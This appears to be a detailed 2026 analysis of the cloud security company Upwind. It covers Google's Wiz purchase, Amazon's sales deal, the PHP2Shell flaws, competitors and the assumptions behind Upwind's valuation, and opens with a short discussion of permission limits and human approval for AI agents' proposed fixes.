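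Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do. The owners could let Blue read but not change anything, and let Green propose changes but not accept them. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes a similar arrangement for one of the company's cloud agents, which can draft a repair but must wait for an administrator to approve it.

Approval works only if people read what they approve. If Green sends two engineers 60 pull requests a day, they will soon click "accept" without looking. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals" and recommends saving human review for high-risk decisions. The tea shop could let a library update for its photograph tool go through once the automatic tests pass, and require an engineer's approval for anything that affects payments or permissions.

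The shop can also release changes in stages. In the week before Christmas it runs ten copies of the payment program, so it could update one and watch it for an hour. If the new version fails, about a tenth of payments will fail until the owners restore the old one. A staged release won't reveal a repair that runs smoothly but leaves the flaw in place. To catch one, the owners would need to repeat the original attack on the updated copy and then try variations on it, which is how Shen and colleagues caught many of the bad repairs.

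## Why demand for cloud security grew in 2026

Globes attributes the growth of Upwind and similar companies in 2026 to Google's purchase of Wiz, the market leader in cloud security, and to AI making software flaws easier to find and exploit. Customers who left Wiz because of its new owner would shift spending from Wiz to Upwind, whereas a rise in attacks should lead companies to spend more with every supplier.

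### Google's purchase of Wiz

Google Cloud's purchase of Wiz took almost a year to complete, so some accounts date it to 2025 and others to 2026. Kurian (2025) announced the signed agreement on 18 March 2025 in *Google + Wiz*, which gave customers almost a year's notice before Kurian (2026) announced the purchase's completion on 11 March 2026 in *Welcoming Wiz to Google Cloud*.

A cloud security product holds a detailed map of its customer's systems. If the tea shop ran everything on Amazon's cloud and used Wiz, a company owned by Google would know which Amazon services the shop rented, how heavily it used them and how well it had secured them, all of which would be useful to a Google salesperson. There is no evidence that Google uses Wiz's data this way, and contracts may well forbid it, but a cautious buyer might prefer a supplier that doesn't sell its own cloud. Google might also build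 new Wiz features for its own cloud first. A large company that bargains with Amazon, Microsoft and Google over prices may not want one of them to supply the tool that inspects its systems on the other two.

Google replies that Wiz serves every cloud. Kurian promised that Wiz would keep its brand and continue to work on AWS, Microsoft Azure and Oracle's cloud, and that Google would keep offering other companies' security products in its marketplace. Google has a good financial reason to keep the promise, because many companies use several clouds and Wiz would be worth far less than the $32 billion Google paid if it protected only Google's. Wiz has announced more than $1 billion in lifetime sales through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for other companies' software, so neglecting Amazon's customers would damage a large business. Still, neglect could be gradual, and a few months is too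 short a time to rule it out.

The sale probably changed more for Amazon's salespeople than for Wiz's users. A salesperson who recommends Wiz now brings in revenue for Google.

### How Amazon came to sell Upwind

Globes reported in June that Amazon signed an enhanced agreement with Upwind shortly before the Wiz deal, when everyone already knew the deal would go ahead. Globes probably meant the deal's closing in March 2026, because AWS began selling Upwind through its security console two weeks earlier. Under the agreement, Amazon's sales team earns a commission on Upwind's product comparable to the one on Amazon's own. People in the industry described this as "acquiring the Israeli company without actually buying it." According to Globes, only the American data company Databricks had such an arrangement before Upwind.

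Shachar told Globes that Amazon had interviewed many cloud security companies and that several large customers had recommended Upwind to it. He described one of those customers as the world's largest digital bank, which is probably Nubank.

The console is AWS Security Hub, which gathers a customer's security warnings in one place. In February 2026 AWS added a plan called Extended, through which customers can buy other companies' security products. AWS named 14 launch partners, including Upwind and its rival CrowdStrike but not Wiz. (Shachar (2026), in *The Next Wave Is Here*, put the number at "roughly ten".)

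The tea shop's owners would select Upwind in the console. AWS (2026) explains that Amazon is the seller of record, so the shop would buy from AWS and see the charge on its AWS bill. It could pay by use or at a flat rate, with no long-term commitment. If the product worked well, the owners could later sign a longer contract at a lower price, as AWS recommends. Upwind's findings would appear in Security Hub beside Amazon's own. According to SecurityBrief UK, Security Hub shows possible attack routes across the customer's AWS services, and Upwind's runtime data help establish whether a problem is active in the live system.

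This matters most for a small supplier. A large company may spend months agreeing on contract, billing and support terms with a new vendor, but an existing AWS customer can skip much of that. Shachar summarized the process as "You find us. You click. You're protected", but customers still have to grant access and install sensors.

Amazon also has a competing product, Security Hub. AWS's *We invited a direct competitor into Security Hub Extended* acknowledges that Upwind and Security Hub's basic plan both check settings and scan for vulnerabilities. It also reports that Upwind has closed more deals through the Extended plan than any other partner, some of them worth millions of dollars. Amazon profits from these sales and gives no total, but its post confirms that the two companies sell together. The post doesn't mention the commission, so Globes is the only source for the claim about Databricks.

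Much less is known about Microsoft. In June, Globes wrote that Microsoft had "made no dramatic moves", although its salespeople had recently begun marketing Upwind on Microsoft Marketplace. In September, Globes referred to "enhanced agreements with Amazon and Microsoft". Microsoft may have signed an agreement over the summer, or Globes may have overstated its June report when summarising it.

Upwind's closeness to Amazon carries risks. A company that avoids Wiz because Google owns it may also hesitate over a product that Amazon's sales team is paid to recommend. Amazon isn't among Upwind's named investors, an important difference from Google's ownership of Wiz, but Amazon could raise its fees, improve its own scanner or start favouring another partner.

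### Are customers leaving Wiz?

The best evidence that customers are switching to Upwind is a single case reported by AWS, in which a large company replaced its cloud-native application protection platform (CNAPP) with Upwind through the Extended plan. AWS names neither the company nor the product it dropped, which could have been Wiz or any of several others. AWS says the company switched for Upwind's view of running software and a simpler price, and doesn't list Google's ownership of Wiz as a reason.

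Amazon's AWS store lists three paid services for moving from Wiz to Upwind. The Upwind Migration Accelerator is for smaller customers, the Upwind Enterprise Migration Program is for those with several cloud accounts or teams, and the Upwind Strategic Enterprise Migration Program is for the largest and most regulated. In the Accelerator, specialists from the consulting firm ControlPlane install Upwind alongside Wiz, compare what the two products find, and write a plan for the move. The listing suggests that the seller expects customers for this service, but it doesn't show that anyone has bought it.

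Customer lists don't show whether companies are leaving Wiz for Upwind. Siemens appears on both Upwind's list and Wiz's homepage, *AI Cybersecurity for All Your Cloud and AI Applications*. It may use the two products in different divisions, or one of the vendors may be showing an old logo. Wiz also lists Salesforce as a customer, even though Salesforce's investment arm owns part of Upwind. None of the three security executives quoted in Upwind's October press release says his company left Wiz.

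Globes refers to a "vacuum" created by Google's purchase of Wiz and to customers looking for an alternative, but it doesn't name any of them. Its October article lists Wiz among the companies "experiencing significant growth", which is hard to reconcile with a vacuum, although Wiz could be growing while losing some customers. Upwind could also benefit without any customers leaving Wiz. Suppose a retailer on AWS is buying its first cloud security product. An Amazon salesperson might have suggested Wiz in 2024 but suggests Upwind in 2026.

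That seems the most likely way the purchase could have helped Upwind, and the timing fits. Globes put Upwind's annual recurring revenue at $30 million in June and estimated it at $80 million or more in October, so much of the growth seems to have come after Amazon began selling the product. But Upwind also released most of its AI products between May and July, so outsiders can't tell which change brought in which customers.

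Google's purchase of Wiz also affected investors. Shachar told Globes that Wiz had proved there was "no glass ceiling" in cloud security. He also knew dozens of entrepreneurs who had stayed out of the field because Wiz was so good. After the sale, investors who wanted a large independent cloud security company had few to choose from. This would have raised the price of Upwind's shares even if the company had sold no additional subscriptions.

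### AI and the growing list of known flaws

In its October article, Globes describes attackers using AI to exploit vulnerabilities that AI has found, but it gives no figures for how many are found or exploited this way. Attackers exploit only a small share of known vulnerabilities, so if AI finds many more, security teams will have more to read through before they find the dangerous ones. That is a strong argument for a product that sorts vulnerabilities by risk, whether or not it uses runtime data.

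After a flaw is found, companies that use the software still have to wait for its maintainers to release a fixed version before they can update. Until then, they can check whether the flawed program is running and exposed, restrict access to it, and watch for signs of an attack.

Nine companies that build tools for AI developers disclosed security incidents in October, according to *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026). Read and McCarthy added three more companies to their list in the first days of November. They attribute a series of these attacks to AI agents and say the attacks led to large-scale "LLMjacking", the use of stolen access to language models. Both work for Wiz, which sells protection against such attacks, but most entries on their list link to the affected company's own statement.

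### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language, runs a large share of the world's websites, including those built with WordPress and Drupal. In October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10. Website owners had to install the new version themselves or wait for a repaired package from their software supplier. The American cybersecurity agency CISA gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October. Banks in Japan went offline rather than wait, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*.

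Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers knew about the PHP2Shell flaw before AI was credited with discovering it. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, counts it among the year's AI-discovered flaws, and Globes also credits AI models with the discovery. AI may have helped researchers find the flaw again or see how dangerous it was.

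Attackers began trying to exploit the flaws almost immediately. By 22 October the internet services company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, Constantin writes, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed. Palo Alto Networks then linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim two days later. Sophos retracted a similar claim. On 26 October CISA added the flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, though Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, notes that the agency counts failed attempts as exploitation.

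The first solid proof that the flaws could be exploited came from unpatched decoy servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on these decoys. Karimi had deliberately configured them to make the attack easier, so the result didn't show that the attack would work reliably elsewhere.

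Reports of victims followed within days. The security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks, according to Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026). Another firm, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign that combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take full control of 25 servers. The servers were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and three belonged to an environment affiliated with the American government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). The attacker had picked 240 targets from a much longer list, making the campaign far more selective than the indiscriminate wave that people had feared.

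These reports add up to about 31 break-ins, or slightly fewer if the two firms' counts overlap. The real number is surely higher, since victims can take months to notice an intruder and often don't disclose the break-in when they do. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw on 23 November, so October's fixes had not ended the problem. In December, Irei was still asking whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

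Globes gave a more dramatic account in its 28 October article about Upwind's funding round. It reported that the flaw "affected about 70% of all websites" and that hackers and state-sponsored groups hostile to the West then exploited it in AI-driven attacks. The 70% is an estimate of how many websites use PHP, and only a minute fraction of those are confirmed to have been broken into. Dream's report partly supports the claim about the attacks. The attacker's infrastructure had an AI coding tool installed, and the style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them. But these are signs of AI assistance in one suspected state-linked group, and Globes describes much broader activity.

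The PHP flaws also came too late to explain Upwind's valuation. Globes and CTech reported the $3.8 billion figure on 2 September, seven weeks before the alarm over the flaws, and most of the year's sales growth had presumably happened by then.

They are still a fair test of what runtime data can add. If the tea shop's catalogue were written in PHP, an ordinary scan could find the old version, and the shop could update it without needing a sensor. A sensor would help determine whether an attempt had succeeded, which Palo Alto Networks and Sophos got wrong. Karimi determined this by matching each incoming request to the command shell that the web server then started, and a sensor on the catalogue's machine could record the same sequence.

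But the 25 servers in Dream's report were running a large vendor's firewall software. Customers usually can't install another company's sensor on a firewall, so in this attack, the most serious one confirmed, a product like Upwind's would probably have detected only the intruder's later activity on other machines.

### Rivals with sensors of their own

Upwind's main competitors arrived at cloud security from different directions, and most now combine scanning from outside with some kind of sensor.

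| Company | Original business | Main source of runtime data |
|---|---|---|
| Wiz | Agentless scanning of clouds | A sensor it added later |
| Palo Alto Networks | Network firewalls | Sensors on cloud workloads, sold with agentless scanning |
| CrowdStrike | Sensors for laptops and servers | The same family of sensors, extended to cloud workloads |
| Datadog | Monitoring of software performance | The monitoring software its customers already install |
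| Sweet Security | Sensors for cloud workloads | An eBPF sensor |
| Upwind | Sensors for cloud workloads | An eBPF sensor |

Wiz now promises on its homepage to connect "code, cloud, and runtime" in a single graph, a description that would also fit Upwind's map. Kurian likewise writes in his post that Wiz maps "runtime behavior" and protects AI workloads while they run. Owning a sensor no longer sets Upwind apart from any company in the table. AWS explains Upwind's advantage by saying that most cloud security products "scan configurations periodically", which describes the market of a few years ago.

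CrowdStrike and Datadog have a head start with some customers. If the tea shop already used Datadog to check whether its payment program was slow, turning on a security feature would be less work than installing a new supplier's software. Datadog still reportedly offered nearly $4 billion for Upwind, so Upwind presumably had something Datadog would have struggled to build, though that could have been its engineers or customer list. Sweet Security is the closest match to Upwind in method, and Google doesn't own it either.

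Upwind has meanwhile become more like its rivals by widening its product range. Shachar told Globes that customers who bought the real-time product kept asking for related ones, such as API protection, because they wanted as much as possible from one supplier. He believes that companies which stayed with a single speciality were "left out of the game" once Palo Alto Networks and Wiz had taught customers to expect a full range. His examples include Sysdig, which has sold runtime security for years. If he is right about Sysdig, good runtime data were not enough to win this market before, and Upwind's wider range and Amazon's salespeople explain much of its success.

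Customers may still use the products differently. A company can run Wiz for years on scanning alone, without installing its sensor, whereas Upwind designed its ranking of vulnerabilities around runtime data. Upwind also checks whether a program has executed the exact faulty function, which is more detailed than checking whether a library is loaded. It is unclear whether this leads to better decisions, because no independent comparison of the two companies' sensors seems to have been published.

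The migration service in Amazon's store is close to the right experiment because it runs both products on the same systems. But its listing advertises "reduced alert noise" before the comparison has started, and consultants who sell a move to Upwind have an obvious reason to favour it. A customer could run its own trial by installing both sensors on copies of ten servers, leaving the old version of PHP on one copy, and attacking that copy. The security team would record which product detected the command shell, how long it took, and how many other alerts they had to read that day.

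## What the $3.8 billion price assumes

Upwind has published its revenue growth rates but never its revenue. The available estimates come from Globes, which attributes some to unnamed sources and gives no source for the rest. Some estimates are for revenue and others are for annual recurring revenue (ARR), and they are not all consistent with each other.

| Published in 2026 | Figure | Period or date | Origin |
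|---|---|---|---|
| January | Revenue up 900% | One year | Upwind |
| June | ARR of $30 million | June | Globes |
| September | Revenue under $20 million | 2025 | Globes |
| September | Revenue of $50–60 million | January to early September | Globes, an estimate |
| September | ARR of $100 million | End of 2026 | Unnamed sources in Globes |
| October | Revenue quadrupled | "In 2026" | Upwind |
| October | ARR quadrupled | Since the start of the year | Upwind, according to Globes |
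| October | ARR of $80 million or more | "For 2026" | Globes, an estimate |

Upwind's October revenue claim is vague. It could compare the first ten months of 2026 with all of 2025 or with the same months of 2025, or it could compare one recent month with January. The ARR claim is clearer because it compares two dates.

Both claims can be true. Suppose ARR rose steadily from $2 million to $20 million during 2025, and from $20 million to $80 million between January and late October 2026. ARR would have averaged $11 million in 2025, producing $11 million of revenue. In 2026 it would have averaged $50 million, producing about $42 million of revenue in ten months. Revenue and ARR would each have roughly quadrupled. But Upwind's valuation would be 47.5 times its ARR and about 90 times its revenue for the year so far, so confusing ARR with revenue would put the multiple off by a factor of nearly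 two.

The September revenue estimate of $50–60 million is harder to believe. Even if ARR had already climbed from $20 million to $80 million by the end of August, eight months of subscriptions would have produced only about $33 million. The estimate may be of ARR, since it falls between June's $30 million and October's $80 million. It could also be the total value of contracts signed, which can include payments for later years.

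October's $80 million figure is also uncertain. "ARR for 2026" could mean the level in October or a forecast for December. The reporter may also have calculated the figure by multiplying $20 million, a rough ceiling on Upwind's 2025 revenue, by four, the growth multiple Upwind claimed. The calculations below use $80 million because it is still the best estimate available.

### Tenfold growth from a small base

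A 900% increase means ten times as much, because it is added to the original 100%. If Upwind's revenue was under $20 million in 2025 after growing tenfold, it was under $2 million in 2024. That is believable for a company founded in 2022 that was still building its product.

The 900% growth claim is still hard to check. SiliconANGLE noted in January that Upwind gave no specifics, and placed the growth between the two funding rounds, which were about 13 months apart. Calcalist's *Cyber startup Upwind joins unicorn club with $250 million Series B* also attributes the figure to Upwind, and mentions that Upwind bought Nyx Security, which specialised in protecting running applications, in April 2025. Any revenue that came with Nyx would have raised the growth rate.

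Upwind also reported "200% logo growth", which means its number of customers tripled. If revenue rose tenfold, the average customer was paying more than three times as much as a year earlier. Larger companies may have signed up, or existing customers may have moved from small trials to full contracts.

With revenue this small, the December 2024 valuation had little to do with sales. Investors valued Upwind at an estimated $800–900 million, more than 400 times its yearly revenue of less than $2 million. They were betting on the founders and the product. By October 2026, investors had sales on which to base a valuation. The growth rate had fallen, but in the steady-growth example above, Upwind added $60 million of ARR in the first ten months of 2026, compared with $18 million in all of 2025.

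### From 75 times ARR to 47.5

At $80 million of ARR, the $3.8 billion valuation is a revenue multiple of 47.5. If Upwind reaches $100 million by the end of the year, as Globes' sources predicted, the same price will be 38 times ARR. (If the valuation includes the new $400 million, investors priced the existing business at $3.4 billion, or 42.5 times ARR.)

The multiple has probably fallen since January. ARR has quadrupled to $80 million since the start of the year, so it was $20 million then, and January's $1.5 billion valuation was 75 times ARR. The valuation has grown to only about 2.5 times its January level, so the multiple has dropped by a little more than a third.

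This conclusion doesn't depend entirely on Upwind's growth claim. The multiple could have risen only if January's ARR was above $31.6 million, and Globes put ARR at only $30 million in June. But if January's ARR was close to June's, the multiple was about 50 in January and has hardly changed since.

Globes reported the $3.8 billion valuation on 2 September, so the investors had probably settled on it over the summer, when ARR was lower. If the "revenue" of $50–60 million was really ARR, they valued Upwind at 63 to 76 times ARR, close to the January multiple. Upwind's growth in September and October would then account for most of the apparent discount.

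### What investors paid for other security companies

Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz in March 2025, when Wiz's ARR had reportedly reached $700 million (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That is about 46 times ARR, nearly the same as Upwind's multiple. Everest Group's *Google Cloud’s US$32B Wiz Move* (2025) puts the price at 45 to 65 times revenue and calls that one of the highest multiples ever paid for a security company.

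Wiz had grown by the time the sale closed a year later, and its ARR had reportedly passed $1 billion during 2025 (Çıtak, 2026, *Google completes its largest-ever acquisition with $32 billion Wiz deal*). Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, therefore puts the price at roughly 32 times revenue. The earlier multiple is the fairer comparison because Google and Wiz fixed the price in March 2025.

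Google was also buying all of a market leader nearly nine times Upwind's current size. Wiz's May 2024 funding round is a closer comparison. Fortune reports that Wiz reached $350 million of ARR within four years of its founding. Investors in that round valued it at $12 billion, or about 34 times that ARR. Upwind is about four years old and has less than a quarter of that ARR, but its investors paid a higher multiple.

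| Company | Date | Valuation | ARR | Multiple | Growth in ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz, funding round | May 2024 | $12 billion | $350 million | 34 | Roughly tripled in a year |
| Wiz, sale agreed | March 2025 | $32 billion | $700 million | 46 | Roughly doubled in a year |
| Chainguard | April 2025 | $3.5 billion | $40 million | 88 | Sevenfold in a year |
| Cyera | January 2026 | $9 billion | Over $100 million in June 2025 | Under 90 | Not published |
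| Snyk | Early 2026 | $3.7 billion | $326 million | 11 | 7% in a year |
| Vanta | April 2026 | $4.15 billion | Over $300 million | Under 14 | Tripled in two years |
| Upwind | October 2026 | $3.8 billion | $80 million | 47.5 | Fourfold since January |

Chainguard, which supplies vetted versions of open-source software, is the best match for Upwind in size and speed. *Chainguard secures $356 million Series D as valuation soars to $3.5 billion* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that the company expected to reach $100 million of ARR by the end of its next fiscal year. Its valuation was 35 times that forecast, compared with 38 times for Upwind's $100 million. Upwind's price looks a little less risky, because Chainguard's investors had to wait longer to see whether the forecast was right.

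The multiple for the data security company Cyera is less useful because its last published ARR was seven months old when Fortune (2026) reported its $400 million round in January. If Cyera's ARR had doubled by then, the true multiple was about 45.

Upwind looks expensive next to Vanta, which helps companies prove that they meet security standards. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Vanta's ARR had tripled in two years, which is growth of about 73% a year. Fortune also called Vanta a $4.15 billion startup, but that valuation may be older than the ARR figure. If so, investors paid a higher multiple than the table shows.

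Shares in listed companies are cheaper still. Invezz's *Google’s record-breaking acquisition of Wiz* (2025) put CrowdStrike at 22 times ARR in March 2025, CyberArk at 16 and Zscaler at 12. Those multiples were 19 months old when Upwind announced its round, and share prices had moved by then.

Datadog's recent market value offers a rough comparison. Its revenue was $762 million in the first quarter of 2025, up 25% from a year earlier, according to GuruFocus' *Datadog (DDOG) Eyes Acquisition of Upwind for $1B*. If it kept growing at that rate, its annualized revenue was about $4.3 billion by the third quarter of 2026. The $100 billion market value that Globes reported in October would then be about 23 times revenue, half Upwind's multiple.

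A faster-growing company should have a higher multiple, because investors expect its sales to rise more. If Upwind's ARR doubles again, its $3.8 billion valuation will be 24 times ARR, about the same as Datadog's estimated multiple. But Datadog is already large and profitable, while Upwind's investors are paying for sales it hasn't yet made.

### Tripling the money in five years

For the October investors to triple their money by October 2031, a return of about 25% a year, Upwind would have to be worth $11.4 billion. It would be larger by then and growing more slowly, so buyers might pay 10 times ARR. At that multiple, Upwind would need $1.14 billion of ARR, about 14 times its present $80 million. That requires growth of about 70% a year for five years.

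Fast-growing companies rarely grow at the same rate every year. In the second path in this table, growth slows from 150% in the first year to 25% in the last, and the final figure is almost the same.

| October | ARR at a steady 70% | ARR with slowing growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $80 million | $80 million |
| 2027 | $136 million | $200 million |
| 2028 | $231 million | $400 million |
| 2029 | $393 million | $660 million |
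| 2030 | $668 million | $924 million |
| 2031 | $1,136 million | $1,155 million |

The slowing path is more realistic, and it depends heavily on the next two years, because Upwind would have to multiply its ARR by five by October 2028. If growth instead fell to 60% next year and then to 40%, 30%, 25% and 20%, ARR would be only about $350 million in 2031. At 10 times ARR, Upwind would be worth $3.5 billion, less than its $3.8 billion valuation in the October round.

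The required growth depends heavily on the final multiple. At 20 times ARR, a little below CrowdStrike's multiple in March 2025, Upwind would need $570 million of ARR to be worth $11.4 billion, and the required growth would fall from 70% to 48% a year.

These calculations leave out dilution, the shrinking of existing investors' stakes when a company issues new shares. If later investors and employees received 15% of Upwind, the company would have to be worth $13.4 billion for the October investors to triple their money. At 10 times ARR, reaching that value would require ARR to grow about 76% a year.

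### The investors' case

In *Securing the next generation of cloud and AI workloads with Upwind* (Robinson, Dholakia and colleagues, 2026), Bessemer says it led the January round because of the product's focus on runtime data, its ability to pick out the risks that matter, and the founders' experience. The post doesn't mention revenue, growth or price, so it doesn't explain why Upwind was worth $1.5 billion, let alone $3.8 billion.

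Wiz's history is a better argument. Its ARR passed $100 million two years after its 2020 launch and reportedly passed $1 billion in 2025. Wiz therefore achieved most of the growth in the illustration in about three years, while Upwind would have five. Upwind also has help from Amazon's salespeople.

The market may also be large enough. Upwind's January release cites a forecast by the research firm Frost & Sullivan that CNAPP sales will grow about 28% a year and reach $18.79 billion in 2029. That implies a market of about $9 billion in 2026, of which Upwind's $80 million is slightly under 1%. If the growth continued until 2031, sales would be about $31 billion, and Upwind would need less than 4% of them. That seems a modest share for a successful company, although the estimate relies on a forecast that Upwind chose to quote.

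Even if the investors don't triple their money, they could still recover some or all of it. Datadog's reported offer suggests that at least one buyer would pay about this price, and preferred shares usually protect their owners if a company sells for a disappointing price.

### The sceptics' case

Market growth alone wouldn't justify the price. If Upwind only kept its current market share, its ARR would grow 28% a year to about $275 million in 2031. At 10 times ARR, it would be worth $2.75 billion. So the investors need Upwind to take business from Wiz, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, or to win most of the new customers those companies want.

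Upwind has hundreds of customers and would need nearly 16,000 to reach $1.14 billion of ARR if each paid as much as the average Rapid7 customer. Rapid7, a listed security company, had $832 million of ARR from more than 11,500 customers in the first quarter of 2026, or about $72,000 each, according to its *Financial Highlights*.

Upwind's customers probably pay more than Rapid7's. If Upwind has 400 customers (an invented number), they pay an average of $200,000 a year, and it would need 5,700 customers at that price. Very large contracts would reduce that number, but even Datadog has trouble getting them. Datadog told investors that its median Fortune 500 customer paid less than $500,000 a year as of December 2025. If all 500 companies paid Upwind $500,000 a year, its ARR would be $250 million.

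Snyk, which sells tools that find flaws in developers' code, shows how a valuation can fall when growth slows. Its valuation once reached $7.4 billion. Sacra's *Snyk at $326M ARR growing 7% YoY* (2026) estimates that Snyk's growth slowed from 27% to 7% in a year, and reports that BlackRock, an investor, had cut its valuation of the company to $3.7 billion. Upwind's valuation is slightly higher than that, although Snyk has about four times the ARR.

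Sacra blames Snyk's trouble on competition from Wiz, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, which added code scanning to the security suites that customers were already buying. This should worry Upwind's investors as much as the trouble itself, because these companies could do the same with runtime data. Upwind has a broad suite of its own, but its rivals have far more customers to sell to.

The 10 times ARR in the illustration isn't guaranteed either. Datadog's shares fell 19% in July after one of its strongest quarters in years, according to Insider Monkey's *Datadog (DDOG) Grows Fast, Then Gets Punished For Slowing Down*. Upwind's investors could be right about its sales and still earn much less than they hoped if buyers paid a lower multiple when they sold their shares.

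The price is high but comparable to what investors have paid for other security companies growing this fast. It would be hard to justify if Upwind's growth dropped below about 50% in the next year or two.

### Four undisclosed figures

The most useful missing figure is net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year ago. Datadog's percentage was in the high 110s in early 2025. Upwind's current customers would be paying about $183 million a year by 2031 if its retention were 118%, but only $47 million if it were 90%. Retention matters especially for customers who came through AWS's Extended plan, because they can start without a long-term commitment. If Upwind calculates ARR by multiplying a busy month's usage by twelve, some of that revenue may not recur.

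**Gross margin** is the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the service. Datadog's was 80.3% in the first quarter of 2025. Upwind's could be lower because it processes a constant stream of events from its sensors and pays for the language models behind its AI agents. If Upwind's margin were 60%, a buyer who would pay 10 times ARR for a company with an 80% margin might pay only 7.5 times for Upwind. With $1.14 billion of ARR, Upwind would then be worth about $8.6 billion, and the October investors would slightly more than double their money.

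Upwind was almost certainly losing money in January. It had more than 300 employees, twice as many as a year earlier. If each cost $200,000 a year in pay and other expenses, the total was about $60 million, three times the ARR implied by its growth claim. Sales may since have caught up with costs, or Upwind may have hired so quickly that its losses grew. The new $400 million would last eight years if Upwind lost $50 million a year, but only two if it lost $200 million a year. In the second case, it would have to raise more money by selling new shares, which would dilute the October investors.

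Some investors accept a higher headline valuation in exchange for a larger-than-standard liquidation preference, such as 1.5 times their money. If Upwind agreed to that multiple, the Series C investors would take $600 million from a $2 billion sale instead of $400 million, and the $3.8 billion valuation would overstate the value of ordinary shares even more.
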